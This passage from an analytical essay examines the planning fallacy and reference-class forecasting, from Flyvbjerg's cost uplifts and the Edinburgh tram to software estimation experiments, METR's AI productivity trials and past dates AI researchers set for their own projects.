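Flyvbjerg turned these ideas into a procedure for public spending. In 2003 the UK Treasury told officials to correct for optimism in their estimates of projects' cost, benefits and duration. The Department for Transport then hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out how large the corrections to cost should be. Their method, published in 2004, has three steps.

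The first step is to choose the reference class. It must include enough projects to give meaningful statistics, but only ones similar enough to the new project. Flyvbjerg and Cowi used statistical tests to group projects with a similar risk of overspending, and put roads, rail, and bridges and tunnels in separate classes. The road class had 172 finished projects and the rail class had 46.

Next, the forecaster builds a distribution of overruns by working out how far each project's final cost exceeded the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation. Among the roads, 40% overspent by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%.

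Finally, the forecaster decides how much risk of overspending to accept and reads off the uplift, the percentage to add to the estimate. Someone who accepts a 20% risk on a motorway estimated at £100 million should add 32% and budget £132 million, because 80% of past road projects overran by 32% or less. The table gives the uplifts at two levels of risk.

| Accepted risk of overspending | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
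|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | 55% |

A government with many projects may be content with a 50% risk of a cost overrun, because savings on some projects can pay for overspending on others. A city building one tram line, with no money to cover an overrun, would want a much lower risk. For rail, a 10% risk requires an uplift of 68%.

The details of the project affect the original estimate but not the uplift. In terms of Kahneman and Tversky's formula, Flyvbjerg starts by assuming that nobody can predict which projects will overspend more than others. He would allow managers a smaller uplift only if they had evidence that they were better at estimating than the managers of earlier projects. He also accepts that a larger budget may tempt people to spend more, and recommends tight contracts to prevent this.

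### The Edinburgh tram

The first known use of reference-class forecasting was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for Line 2 of a proposed tram in Edinburgh. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), Flyvbjerg writes that neither he nor Kahneman had previously come across a genuine reference-class forecast of a project's costs and benefits.

The promoter, Transport Initiatives Edinburgh, a company owned by the city council, estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism. Arup replaced the 25% with the uplifts for rail, which gave £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these figures might be too low, because the uplifts were for projects ready for approval and Line 2 was at an earlier stage.

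The plan then changed, so Arup's figures are not directly comparable with the final cost. In December 2007 the council approved a line from the airport to Newhaven. The company's estimate for this line included a 15% allowance for risk on construction costs, which it said had a 90% chance of being enough.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, describe how the company abandoned the outside view. In 2005 it classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a category with data from only three projects, all roads. It then cut the recommended uplift from 44% to 24%, citing its progress in managing 237 identified risks. By 2007 it was using no uplift. Instead, its staff listed the risks, judged how likely and how expensive each was, and ran a computer simulation to see how they might combine.

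The simulation depended on the staff's own judgments, so it was still an inside view. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that, in data on earlier rail projects, a 90% chance of staying within budget required an allowance of about 70%. They also calculate that the official guidance required £72.6 million for the two planned phases together. The company had allowed £51.6 million, though it had argued that its allowance was larger than the guidance required.

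The schedule for moving underground pipes and cables had the same problem. The company planned for the work to take about 14 months, although similar work in Manchester and Birmingham had taken about two years and covered much shorter stretches of street. In Edinburgh it was still incomplete in 2011, four years after it began. According to *Chapter 25* of the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's findings, each new schedule relied on a rate of work that nobody had yet achieved. According to *Chapter 21*, this work alone went about £50 million over budget.

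| Date | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Line 2, promoter's estimate | about £320 million |
| 2004 | Line 2, Arup's figure for an 80% chance | £400 million |
| 2007 | Airport to Newhaven, company's estimate | £498 million |
| 2007 | Airport to Newhaven, council's budget | £545 million |
| 2014 | Airport to York Place (a shorter line), inquiry's best estimate | £836 million |

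The council had expected the trams to run from the summer of 2011, about three and a half years after it approved the plan. They started on 31 May 2014, almost six and a half years after approval, an overrun ratio of about 1.8. The line also stopped short of Newhaven. The inquiry calculated that the full route would cost more than £1,043 million, nearly twice the budget.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overspending at 52% after inflation, so an uplift of 40% would have been too small and one of 57% just enough. However, they calculated this before the inquiry published its higher total, so even 57% might have fallen short. One tram project also cannot show whether the uplifts are right, because about one project in five should exceed a budget that has an 80% chance of being enough.

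The inquiry mainly blamed poor management. The company had never delivered a major project, and it signed the construction contract while the design was unfinished and many pipes were still in the way. These findings are compatible with the outside view. Earlier rail projects also had management problems, which probably contributed to their overspending, so a forecaster who uses their final costs allows for such problems without having to predict which ones will occur.

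Lord Hardie, who led the inquiry, recommended that the business case for any future light-rail project allow for optimism bias, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2023). The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reported that the plan for extending the tram line to Newhaven included £50 million for this.

### How large overruns usually are

Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that nine out of ten large infrastructure projects cost more than planned, and that this has not improved in 70 years of records. Software projects also tend to exceed their estimates. For *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (2004), Moløkken-Østvold reviewed surveys from several countries and ran his own in Norway. The table compares his averages with Flyvbjerg's.

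| Projects | What overran | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | Cost | 44.7% |
| Bridges and tunnels | Cost | 33.8% |
| Roads | Cost | 20.4% |
| Software, earlier surveys | Effort (hours of work) | 30–40% |
| Software, earlier surveys | Schedule | 20–25% |
| Software, Norway | Effort | 41% |
| Software, Norway | Schedule | 25% |

Individual projects varied widely around these averages. Between 60% and 80% of the software projects in the earlier surveys took more work than planned, so a sizeable minority did not. At the other extreme, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that 6% of 63 light-rail projects overspent by 143% or more.

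The transport figures measure cost, but AGI forecasts are about time. In software, schedules overran by a smaller percentage than effort did, and the evidence from construction is similar. In a 2002 review for the Treasury, the consultancy Mott MacDonald recommended a starting uplift of 66% for the cost of unusual civil engineering projects and 25% for their duration. A forecaster who applied typical cost overruns to dates would probably correct them too much.

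Moløkken-Østvold criticizes the software surveys, including how they chose their projects. Average effort overruns in widely cited surveys range from 18% to 89%, or to 189% on another reading of the highest one. He also found that "estimate" has no agreed meaning. It can refer to the amount of work developers think most likely, the budget, or the price a company offers a client to win a contract. A project that exceeds a deliberately low price has not necessarily taken more work than the developers expected.

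Researchers also calculate errors in different ways. If developers estimate 100 hours and take 150, the error is 50% of the estimate but 33% of the actual time. Moløkken-Østvold interviewed people for his Norwegian survey instead of mailing questionnaires, so that he could clear up misunderstandings. He compared the actual work with the amount that developers had thought most likely. His result was still close to the earlier averages, which is some reason to trust them.

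### Other explanations for overruns

Planners may understate costs on purpose, so overruns do not prove that they are optimistic. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, argue that this happens often. American cities compete for public money to build transit systems, and a city with an honest estimate may lose to one that makes its project look cheaper. Some forecasters have said they keep estimates low for the public's benefit, to encourage officials to cut costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that a falsely low estimate can lead a government to choose a worse project over a better one.

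Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical mistakes can't explain the errors in transport estimates, because such mistakes would be too high about as often as too low and would shrink as data and methods improved. The errors in transport estimates are lopsided and have not shrunk. This pattern could come from lying or from optimism, since optimism can also persist for decades. Kahneman and Tversky compared such errors to optical illusions, which still look convincing to people who know about them.

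Flyvbjerg accepts that both optimism and lying produce low estimates, and thinks lying matters more when political pressure is strong. Reference-class forecasting could correct either, since it uses the final costs of other projects instead of the planner's opinion. However, people who want a low estimate have no reason to use it, so he also recommends independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts.

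In the Norwegian survey, public software projects took 67% more work than estimated on average, compared with 21% for private ones. Moløkken-Østvold attributes the gap to political, organisational and individual differences between the two kinds of client. Political pressure could therefore be part of the explanation, but his comparison does not isolate it.

Overruns can also occur when nobody is lying and estimates are accurate on average. Suppose five companies bid for a job that would take any of them 1,000 hours, and they estimate 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 hours. The average is right, but if the client chooses the lowest bid, the work will take 25% longer than the winner estimated. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik note that companies with overoptimistic estimates are more likely to win software contracts. Moløkken-Østvold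 advises clients not to choose a supplier on price alone.

This winning-bid effect probably explains some of the overruns in software, but it cannot explain the planning fallacy in general. Buehler and colleagues did not select the students in their experiments for predicting early dates, and the students still finished late.

Peter Love, who studies construction costs, and his co-authors put more weight on changes of scope, when a client decides to build something different after approving the budget. For example, a city that adds a station has not necessarily underestimated the cost of the original line. Flyvbjerg replies that clients change their plans so often that a realistic estimate should allow for it. The Edinburgh tram fits both arguments, because its cost increase could be put down to a change of scope or to a failure to expect one. The price of the main construction contract rose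 from £239 million to £427 million for a shorter line, partly because it treated completing the unfinished design as a change that the company had to pay for.

Not all of these explanations apply to AI researchers. A researcher who answers a survey about HLMI is not bidding for a contract and gains little by naming an early date. The head of an AI company who is raising money has incentives more like those of a city competing for a grant. If most overruns came from deliberate understatement or from choosing the lowest bid, they would be weak evidence about the dates researchers give in surveys.

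### Finished and similar cases

Reference-class forecasting works only if there are finished cases that resemble the new one. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some forecasts have almost no relevant past cases, such as when researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Flyvbjerg also says that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. He does not see this as a problem for most large projects, because a city's first tram, for example, uses the same technology as other cities' trams.

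The reference class needs to include slow cases as well as fast ones. If ten teams started work five years ago and four have finished, all four took five years or less, and an average based on them alone will be too short. A class that includes only completed projects also leaves out failed projects, like the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up.

Choosing which cases count as similar takes judgment, so optimism can return at this step. For a new book, the class could be the author's other books, books on the same topic, or all hardback novels. A narrow class may contain too few cases, and a broad one may contain cases that are too different. In Edinburgh, the planners compared their tram with seven other British and Irish light-rail projects, none of which had overspent by more than 25%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier thought light rail was similar enough to other rail that the planners could have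 used a larger class, in which much higher overspending was common.

No AGI project has been completed. A forecaster could follow Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion and look at how wrong past forecasts of AI milestones were, but would still have to decide whether AGI is similar enough to those milestones for the forecasting errors to be relevant.

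## Whether technical closeness makes project estimates more optimistic

Technical knowledge should help people estimate a project, but it also makes it easy for them to take the inside view, because they can list the steps and add up the hours. Moløkken-Østvold and Magne Jørgensen found no earlier research on how people in different web-development roles estimate, and ran an experiment that they published in 2005.

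### Twenty estimates for one website

The experiment took place at the Norwegian branch of an international company that built websites for clients. The branch's roughly 70 employees estimated projects by judgment, without a database of earlier ones. In the first ten months of 2001, 57% of its 275 projects took more work than estimated and 7% took less.

Projects with a lot of programming seemed to overrun more often. On seven projects that the researchers picked for their unusually large amounts of design work, the company could not bill clients for 6% of the hours, compared with 15% for all projects. Programmers might be more optimistic than designers, but programming may also run into more unexpected problems, and designers may find it easier to cut work when a project is late. To rule out these other explanations, the researchers needed people in different roles to estimate the same project.

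The researchers chose 20 employees at random, five from each of four roles. The developers and project managers all had a technical education. The designers and the engagement managers, who dealt with clients and contracts, had studied subjects such as design and business. Each person had about an hour to read a client's two-page specification and estimate how many working hours the project would most likely take. The client published a technical encyclopaedia on paper and CD-ROM and wanted to sell it online.

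The company had just started this project, although none of the 20 knew about it. The company had planned for 1,240 hours, and the work took 2,365. The overrun ratios below use each role's average estimate.

| Role | Background | Average estimate (hours) | Lowest and highest | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement managers | Non-technical | 1,487 | 547 and 2,286 | 1.6 |
| Designers | Non-technical | 1,204 | 620 and 1,500 | 2.0 |
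| Project managers | Technical | 996 | 300 and 1,820 | 2.4 |
| Developers | Technical | 665 | 220 and 960 | 3.6 |

The technical staff estimated 830 hours on average and the non-technical staff 1,345. If the two groups tended to estimate alike, a gap this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 2% of the time. All 20 estimates were too low, so both groups were too optimistic, though the non-technical staff were less so.

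The technical staff should have had an advantage on this project because programming made up 56% of the work, compared with 35% in the company's average project. They also averaged 7.5 years in the industry, against 5.1 for the others. When the researchers divided all 20 people by experience, the less experienced half gave slightly higher estimates, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

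### Adding up parts and looking skilled

Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen thought the technical staff's method was one likely cause of their optimism. Eight of the ten had divided the project into parts, estimated each part and added up the hours. Only two of the non-technical staff did this, while six considered the project as a whole, for example by recalling similar ones, which the researchers compare to taking the outside view. A designer who doesn't know how to program a search function has little choice but to estimate this way, because she can't say how many hours the function needs.

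People who estimate a project by adding up its parts can forget some of them. Four of the technical staff and one of the non-technical staff said afterwards that they had left out activities. But the evidence that the method affected the estimates is weak. The median estimate was 937 hours among people who added up parts and 1,260 among those who considered the whole, and with so few people a gap of that size could easily be chance. It was also smaller than the gap between the technical and non-technical staff, so the method probably explains only part of the difference between those two groups.

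The other explanation is that low estimates made developers look skilled, because the company judged them partly on how quickly they delivered. It judged designers on quality, which gave them a reason to ask for more time. Staff also got little feedback on the accuracy of their estimates, so optimistic developers might never have learned that they were usually wrong.

The participants' opinions of their own records fit this. Seven of the non-technical staff said they usually underestimated and none said they usually overestimated, compared with four and two of the technical staff. Oddly, this makes the non-technical staff the better example of the planning fallacy, because more of them knew they usually underestimated and they still gave estimates that were too low.

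An experiment with 20 people at one company cannot separate these causes. Roles were not randomly assigned, so people who become programmers may have been more optimistic to begin with. Those with more technical knowledge also faced more pressure to look quick. Developers and designers did not normally estimate whole projects, and all the participants knew the company would not use their figures.

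The researchers also compared the estimates with only one project, and another team might have built the same website in fewer hours. If the work had taken 900 hours, the technical staff would have looked like the better estimators. This is less of a worry because the company's records show that most of its projects took longer than planned.

### Discussion in mixed groups

After estimating alone, the 20 employees formed five groups, each with one person from every role, and had about an hour to agree on an estimate. The group estimates averaged 1,548 hours, compared with 1,088 for the individual ones. All five were still too low, though one came close at 2,251 hours. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone for their personal opinion again.

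| Role | Average estimate alone (hours) | Average personal estimate after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement managers | 1,487 | 1,560 |
| Designers | 1,204 | 1,440 |
| Project managers | 996 | 1,570 |
| Developers | 665 | 1,124 |

Discussion removed most of the gap between technical and non-technical staff. The technical staff's average estimate rose from 830 hours to 1,347, and the non-technical staff's rose from 1,345 to 1,500. Most of the remaining gap came from one developer who kept his estimate of 220 hours. The other nine technical staff averaged 1,472.

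The groups identified activities that individuals had forgotten, including some that no member had listed alone. This suggests that many of the technical staff lacked information their colleagues could supply. It does not rule out the wish to look skilled as another cause of low estimates, since a developer who hears three colleagues give higher figures may no longer worry that a high one will make him look slow.

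By contrast, planning in a group made people more optimistic in the 2005 study by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin. The web company's groups may have done better because their members had different jobs and had already made their own estimates. The web company experiment also had no comparison group of people who spent a second hour thinking alone, so extra time may explain some of their improvement.

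### Listing more risks

Thinking about what might go wrong sometimes makes estimates more optimistic, although it should add hours, as remembering a forgotten activity does. In a 2004 study by Sanna and Schwarz, students who listed 12 ways they could fail an exam expected a better result than students who listed three. Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* reports four experiments that looked for the same effect among software professionals.

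He randomly divided the participants in each experiment. Some named one risk or up to three, and the others searched longer for risks. In the first three experiments, developers then estimated the hours they would need to build a small web system and the chance that the project would go well. In the fourth, project managers estimated only the chance that a conference would succeed. The table lists the result for the short search first.

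| Participants | Average number of risks | Median estimate (hours) | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 and 3.0 | 160 and 150 | 80% and 80% |
| 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 and 3.4 | 120 and 80 | 80% and 85% |
| 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 and 4.1 | 316 and 200 | 70% and 80% |
| 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9 and 7.9 | Not asked | 55% and 70% |

Estimated hours were lower with the longer search in all three developer experiments, and confidence was higher in three of the four experiments. The differences in hours were not statistically significant in any single experiment. Chance alone would produce combined results this strong in the expected direction about 6% of the time (using Stouffer's method for the three experiments), so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

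In the Polish experiment, the lower estimates were probably less accurate. Four companies had already built almost the same system, with a median effort of about 700 hours, so the developers who searched longer for risks were further from a realistic figure than those who named only one risk.

One possible reason is that people name the worst risks first. The Polish developers who made a long list rated 15 of their 25 first risks as highly severe, but only three of their last ones. They then made their estimates with a minor risk fresh in their minds. Listing risks may also have made the developers feel more in control. In Vietnam, 79% of those who made a longer list rated themselves good or very good at this kind of work, compared with 60% of the others. The difference was in the same direction in Ukraine and Poland.

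Jørgensen still advises people to look for risks. His developers worked quickly on simple systems he chose because they had few hidden problems, and someone who discovers a serious problem should raise the estimate. He recommends first estimating the work as if nothing will go wrong, then adding time for each known risk and for risks that nobody has thought of. He had not yet tested this advice.

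All the developers in these experiments had technical knowledge, so the results can't show whether such knowledge makes people optimistic. They concern attention to the details of a project. An AI researcher who spends an hour listing the obstacles to AGI might end up more confident than before, unless she estimates how many months each obstacle will take and adds that time to her forecast.

### Experts who predict how long beginners need

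Technical knowledge may distort estimates even when experts are estimating other people's work and have no reason to appear fast. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Pamela Hinds, as described by the training company OpenSesame, experts predicted how long people who had never used a mobile phone would take to learn simple tasks, such as saving and deleting a voicemail message. The more expert they were, the more they underestimated the time.

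Hinds called this the curse of expertise. Someone who has used voicemail for years may no longer notice the steps that confuse a beginner. Warning people may not help much, because other psychologists have found that those told to watch for this kind of bias show it just as strongly.

Hinds's result applies best to forecasts about less skilled people, such as how quickly a new doctoral student will repeat an experiment or how soon ordinary companies will learn to use an AI system. It applies less well to forecasts of when AI will first reach a milestone, since the first team to reach it is likely to be expert.

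### Experienced developers and AI tools

A more recent experiment allows a comparison between people who did the work and outside experts who predicted the result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, tested whether AI tools made programmers faster.

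The researchers recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. The tasks took two hours on average, and the researchers paid the developers $150 an hour.

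Developers who were allowed to use AI could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic models that were among the best available in the first half of 2025. The researchers also gave experts in economics and machine learning details of the experiment and an incentive to forecast the result accurately. All figures in the table are for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

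| Source of the figure | Time with AI allowed (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI tools made the developers 19% slower, although everyone had expected them to save time. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 16 developers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. Even a 2% slowdown would be far from any of the forecasts.

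The developers did not notice the slowdown. After the study, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, only slightly less than they had forecast. Each developer did some tasks with AI and others without it, but never the same task both ways, so they could not compare the two directly.

The developers' forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24% compares two of their own predictions, one with AI and one without. A developer who underestimated every task by half could still have been right about the 24%. The experiment therefore tests what people believe about a tool. It is not quite a test of the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to finish work later than expected.

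Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the experiment that might explain the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that many of these are specific to the setting, in which experienced people worked on large projects with high standards. In earlier experiments on artificial programming tasks, AI had made developers 21% and 56% faster. The outside experts may have relied on results like these, a reasonable outside view but with the wrong reference class.

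### A second trial with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Neither figure is statistically significant, and the interval for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

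METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much AI now helps, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that forbade AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

These choices probably make AI look less useful than it is, because the missing people and tasks are those where developers expected AI to save the most time. Developers may be wrong about those savings, as the first developers were. METR believes AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but does not consider developers' own reports reliable. Its measurements also became less reliable, because some developers now start an AI tool on one task and work on another while they wait.

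Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It found that on a small but growing share of working days, contributors produced code that three AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours to write without AI. Nobody measured that time directly. The finding is evidence that output has risen, but it does not show whether developers can judge how much AI helps them.

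The second trial does not make the 2025 forecasts correct, because they were about the tools of that time, but it may help show how far off they were. If developers now save about as much time as the first group expected, the forecasters were right that AI would help but were early by perhaps a year. If the saving is still close to zero, they were off by more than that.

### When outsiders are just as wrong

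The outside experts in the METR trial were more optimistic than the developers who did the work. The developers' forecast missed the measured result by 43 percentage points, and both groups of experts missed it by nearly 60. In Buehler and colleagues' tutorial experiment, by contrast, the students doing the work were more optimistic than the observers.

Knowledge of AI made almost no difference either. The machine-learning experts forecast a saving of 38% and the economists 39%. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, while most of the economists were academics, so a financial stake in AI probably doesn't explain the optimism. Both groups may have made the same mistake because they had read the same studies and seen the same impressive test results.

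Each experiment tests a different kind of closeness. The web company compared people with and without technical knowledge, but its developers also had more reason to appear fast. Hinds's experiment is better evidence about the effect of knowledge, because the experts were predicting someone else's work. The METR trial compared the people who did the work with outsiders, and also compared two groups of outsiders who differed in their knowledge of AI. Only the web company's staff estimated a whole project, and no participants in any of the experiments forecast the progress of a field.

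A likely reason the results differ is that only some of the outsiders had useful experience. The web company's designers and engagement managers had worked on many finished websites and could remember roughly how large such projects were. The economists in the METR trial had no comparable record, because few researchers had measured AI's effect on experienced developers working on their own code. Anyone asking outsiders to check AI researchers' predicted dates should find out which past cases they know, since distance from the work did not make the economists more realistic.

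The machine-learning experts in the METR trial expected too much of AI tools that already existed. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 made the opposite mistake about Python, expecting too little of tools that were a year or two away. Adding a few years to every date AI researchers give would not have corrected the first mistake and would have made the second one worse.

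## Dates AI researchers have set for their own projects

The planning fallacy is a mistake people make about their own work, so it should be easiest to find in the dates AI researchers give for their own projects. In each case below, a researcher or laboratory gave a date or duration in advance for its own project, and the outcome can be checked. This section excludes forecasts about the whole field, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast of human-level machines, and includes dates that researchers met as well as dates they missed.

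### Beliefs, targets and pitches

Someone who names a date may be stating what she expects to happen. She may instead be setting a target to organise the work, perhaps because she thinks a team with a hard deadline gets more done even if it finishes late. Or she may be trying to persuade a funder, an investor or a customer.

A missed date is an example of the planning fallacy only if the person who set it believed it. A manager who sets a June deadline but privately expects August has not misjudged the schedule if the team finishes in August. A founder who says June only to win an investment has not misjudged it either, and is acting like the promoters of public works who understate costs on purpose.

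One date can be all of these at once, and the public statement alone rarely shows which. Better evidence comes from what the person says in private, whether the date changes with the audience, and what she spends on the assumption that it is right. For example, a company that believes its robots will be ready in a year should already be applying for permits and hiring people to repair them.

### One summer at Dartmouth

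The term "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). In August 1955, the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay ten people to work together for two months at Dartmouth College. The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer.

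The foundation was more cautious. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy asked for $13,500 for two months, and Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. Morison called the offer "a modest gamble".

The organisers had imagined everyone working on AI together. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) that the participants mostly kept to their own research agendas. They arrived at different times and stayed for different lengths of time. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who presented a program that proved theorems in logic, were the stars of the summer but came for only a few days. McCarthy had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, but it did not happen.

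Some useful work did come out of the summer, though more slowly and in other places. Marvin Minsky described an idea for a program to prove geometry theorems. Another organiser took it back to IBM and gave it to a new employee, with McCarthy as a consultant. McCarthy found the project's programming language inadequate, and in 1958 he proposed Lisp, which became a standard language for AI research.

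Nobody can calculate an overrun ratio for the Dartmouth forecast, because "a significant advance" has no clear end point. The forecast was also conditional on a group of scientists working together for a summer, which never happened.

McCarthy had a warning that this might happen. In 1952 he and Claude Shannon, another of the organisers, invited researchers to contribute to a book, *Automata Studies*. It did not appear until 1956, and McCarthy was disappointed by how few of the papers were about making machines behave intelligently. He chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep the Dartmouth participants' attention on the subject. He knew that invited researchers had followed their own interests once, but expected the Dartmouth participants to act differently. That resembles the planning fallacy, although one book is little past experience to judge from.

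The date was at least partly meant to win funding, since it appeared in a grant application. McCarthy's later account suggests that he believed it and hoped for more than the proposal offered, but he was writing fifty years afterwards. Letters between the organisers would be better evidence, especially any that show whether they lowered their expectations when the foundation cut the time to five weeks.

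### The Summer Vision Project

On 7 July 1966, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote *The Summer Vision Project*, a plan for summer workers to build a large part of a computer vision system. The system would divide a camera picture into likely objects and likely background, and eventually name the objects. In July the workers would write programs to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with plain surfaces and a plain background. In August they would move on to patterned objects, such as a cigarette packet, and then to tools and cups.

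People often say that the professors behind MIT's 1966 Summer Vision Project expected students to solve computer vision in one summer. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a university mailing list, calls that partly a myth. He heard Minsky tell a class that the group was not so naive and had chosen one specific early goal. The July goal fits this account, but extending the work to tools and cups by the end of August was still ambitious.

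Minsky and Papert (1969) report in *1968–1969 Progress Report* that by early 1970 the group had a complete chain of programs that could recognise wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks from a picture. Finding the edges of objects was still a problem. One researcher was developing a program to analyse scenes such as a bowl of fruit.

More than three years after Papert's memo, the group was working with objects about as simple as those he had chosen for July 1966. The comparison is rough because the shapes were different and the newer programs could also learn to identify arrangements such as towers and bridges.

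Papert chose the project partly because he could divide it into parts for people to work on independently. He listed ten parts and assigned people to each. Leslie Lamport, who worked on one part alone, later posted a document called *Summer Vision Programs* with a note saying that it seems to describe what he wrote that summer. So at least some of the parts existed, and the difficulty was making them work together. Minsky and Papert explain in their report that most earlier vision programs processed a picture in a fixed series of steps, each passing its mistakes on to the next. A worker could finish one step on time without bringing the whole system much closer to working.

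Papert wrote the memo for his own staff and had no funder to impress, so his dates look like targets. A historian could test whether he believed them by checking whether he had planned any work for September that needed a finished vision program. By 1969, Minsky and Papert expected such work to take longer, writing that "the time constant for a project of this sort is longer than a year".

### Self-driving cars

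In a TED talk in March 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said that his older son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that he and his team were committed to making sure this didn't happen. Urmson left Google in 2016, and the project became Waymo. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, about a year after Urmson's date. It has since expanded to other American cities.

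Urmson was one year late if he meant that the public would be able to ride in a driverless car somewhere. If he meant that teenagers would no longer need to learn to drive, his date passed long ago and most of them still learn.

In April 2019 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla but is not an AI researcher, told investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. These would be cars that customers already owned, running new software. Tesla did not carry paying passengers in robotaxis until June 2025, when it started with a small number of cars in Austin, Texas, each with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat.

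Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, the year Musk had forecast for his own company. A forecast that some company would offer driverless rides by then would have been correct, but Musk's was wrong by more than four years.

Urmson spoke of a commitment, which suggests a target. His team's internal schedule from 2015 would show whether he also expected to meet it. Musk was speaking to investors, and Tesla raised more than $2 billion from them the next month. That fits a sales pitch, but he may also have believed what he said, since a sincere optimist would have raised money too.

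According to a 2021 memo by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a senior Tesla engineer said that Musk's public claims about full autonomy by the end of that year did not match engineering reality. Musk made these claims after the one about robotaxis. The memo shows that someone closer to the technical work disagreed with Musk, but not that Musk disbelieved his own date.

### Ninety per cent of the code

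In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a much shorter timeline. He thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure.

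Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, his forecast was about the whole software industry, not just Anthropic's own project. For its own code, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged (accepted into the company's software) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

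If the share was still below 90% in May 2026, Amodei's forecast was at least eight months early even for Anthropic. He was right that the share would rise, and it rose very fast, from a few per cent to more than 80% in about fifteen months. But he had expected most of that rise to take less than half as long.

Amodei said in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, but he doubted he would have predicted that progress would take the specific direction of code. With a margin of error of a year or two, he could not reliably forecast that something would happen in three to six months.

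At the same event, Amodei also said Anthropic's models might reach ASL-3 that year. Anthropic's safety policy uses this level for models that could help an unskilled person do work with biological, chemical or radiological weapons that would otherwise take expert training. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level. The forecast succeeded, but it was an easy one because Amodei had said only that the models might reach ASL-3, and Anthropic acted before it was certain that one had.

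It is hard to tell whether Amodei believed the 90% figure or was promoting his product. Anthropic sells AI that writes code, so he had a reason to make the technology sound impressive. But he was also warning his audience about job losses, and he admitted that people might laugh at his wider forecasts for the next ten years. If Anthropic made internal projections in early 2025, they could settle the question. A projection of 90% by September would show that Amodei believed his date, while one of 40% would show that his public forecast was more optimistic than his company's plans.

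### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an AI system that could work like a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the dates at the time as internal goals and said that OpenAI might totally fail to meet them. This is good evidence that they were targets, although The Information called them a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

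OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) says the company has reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

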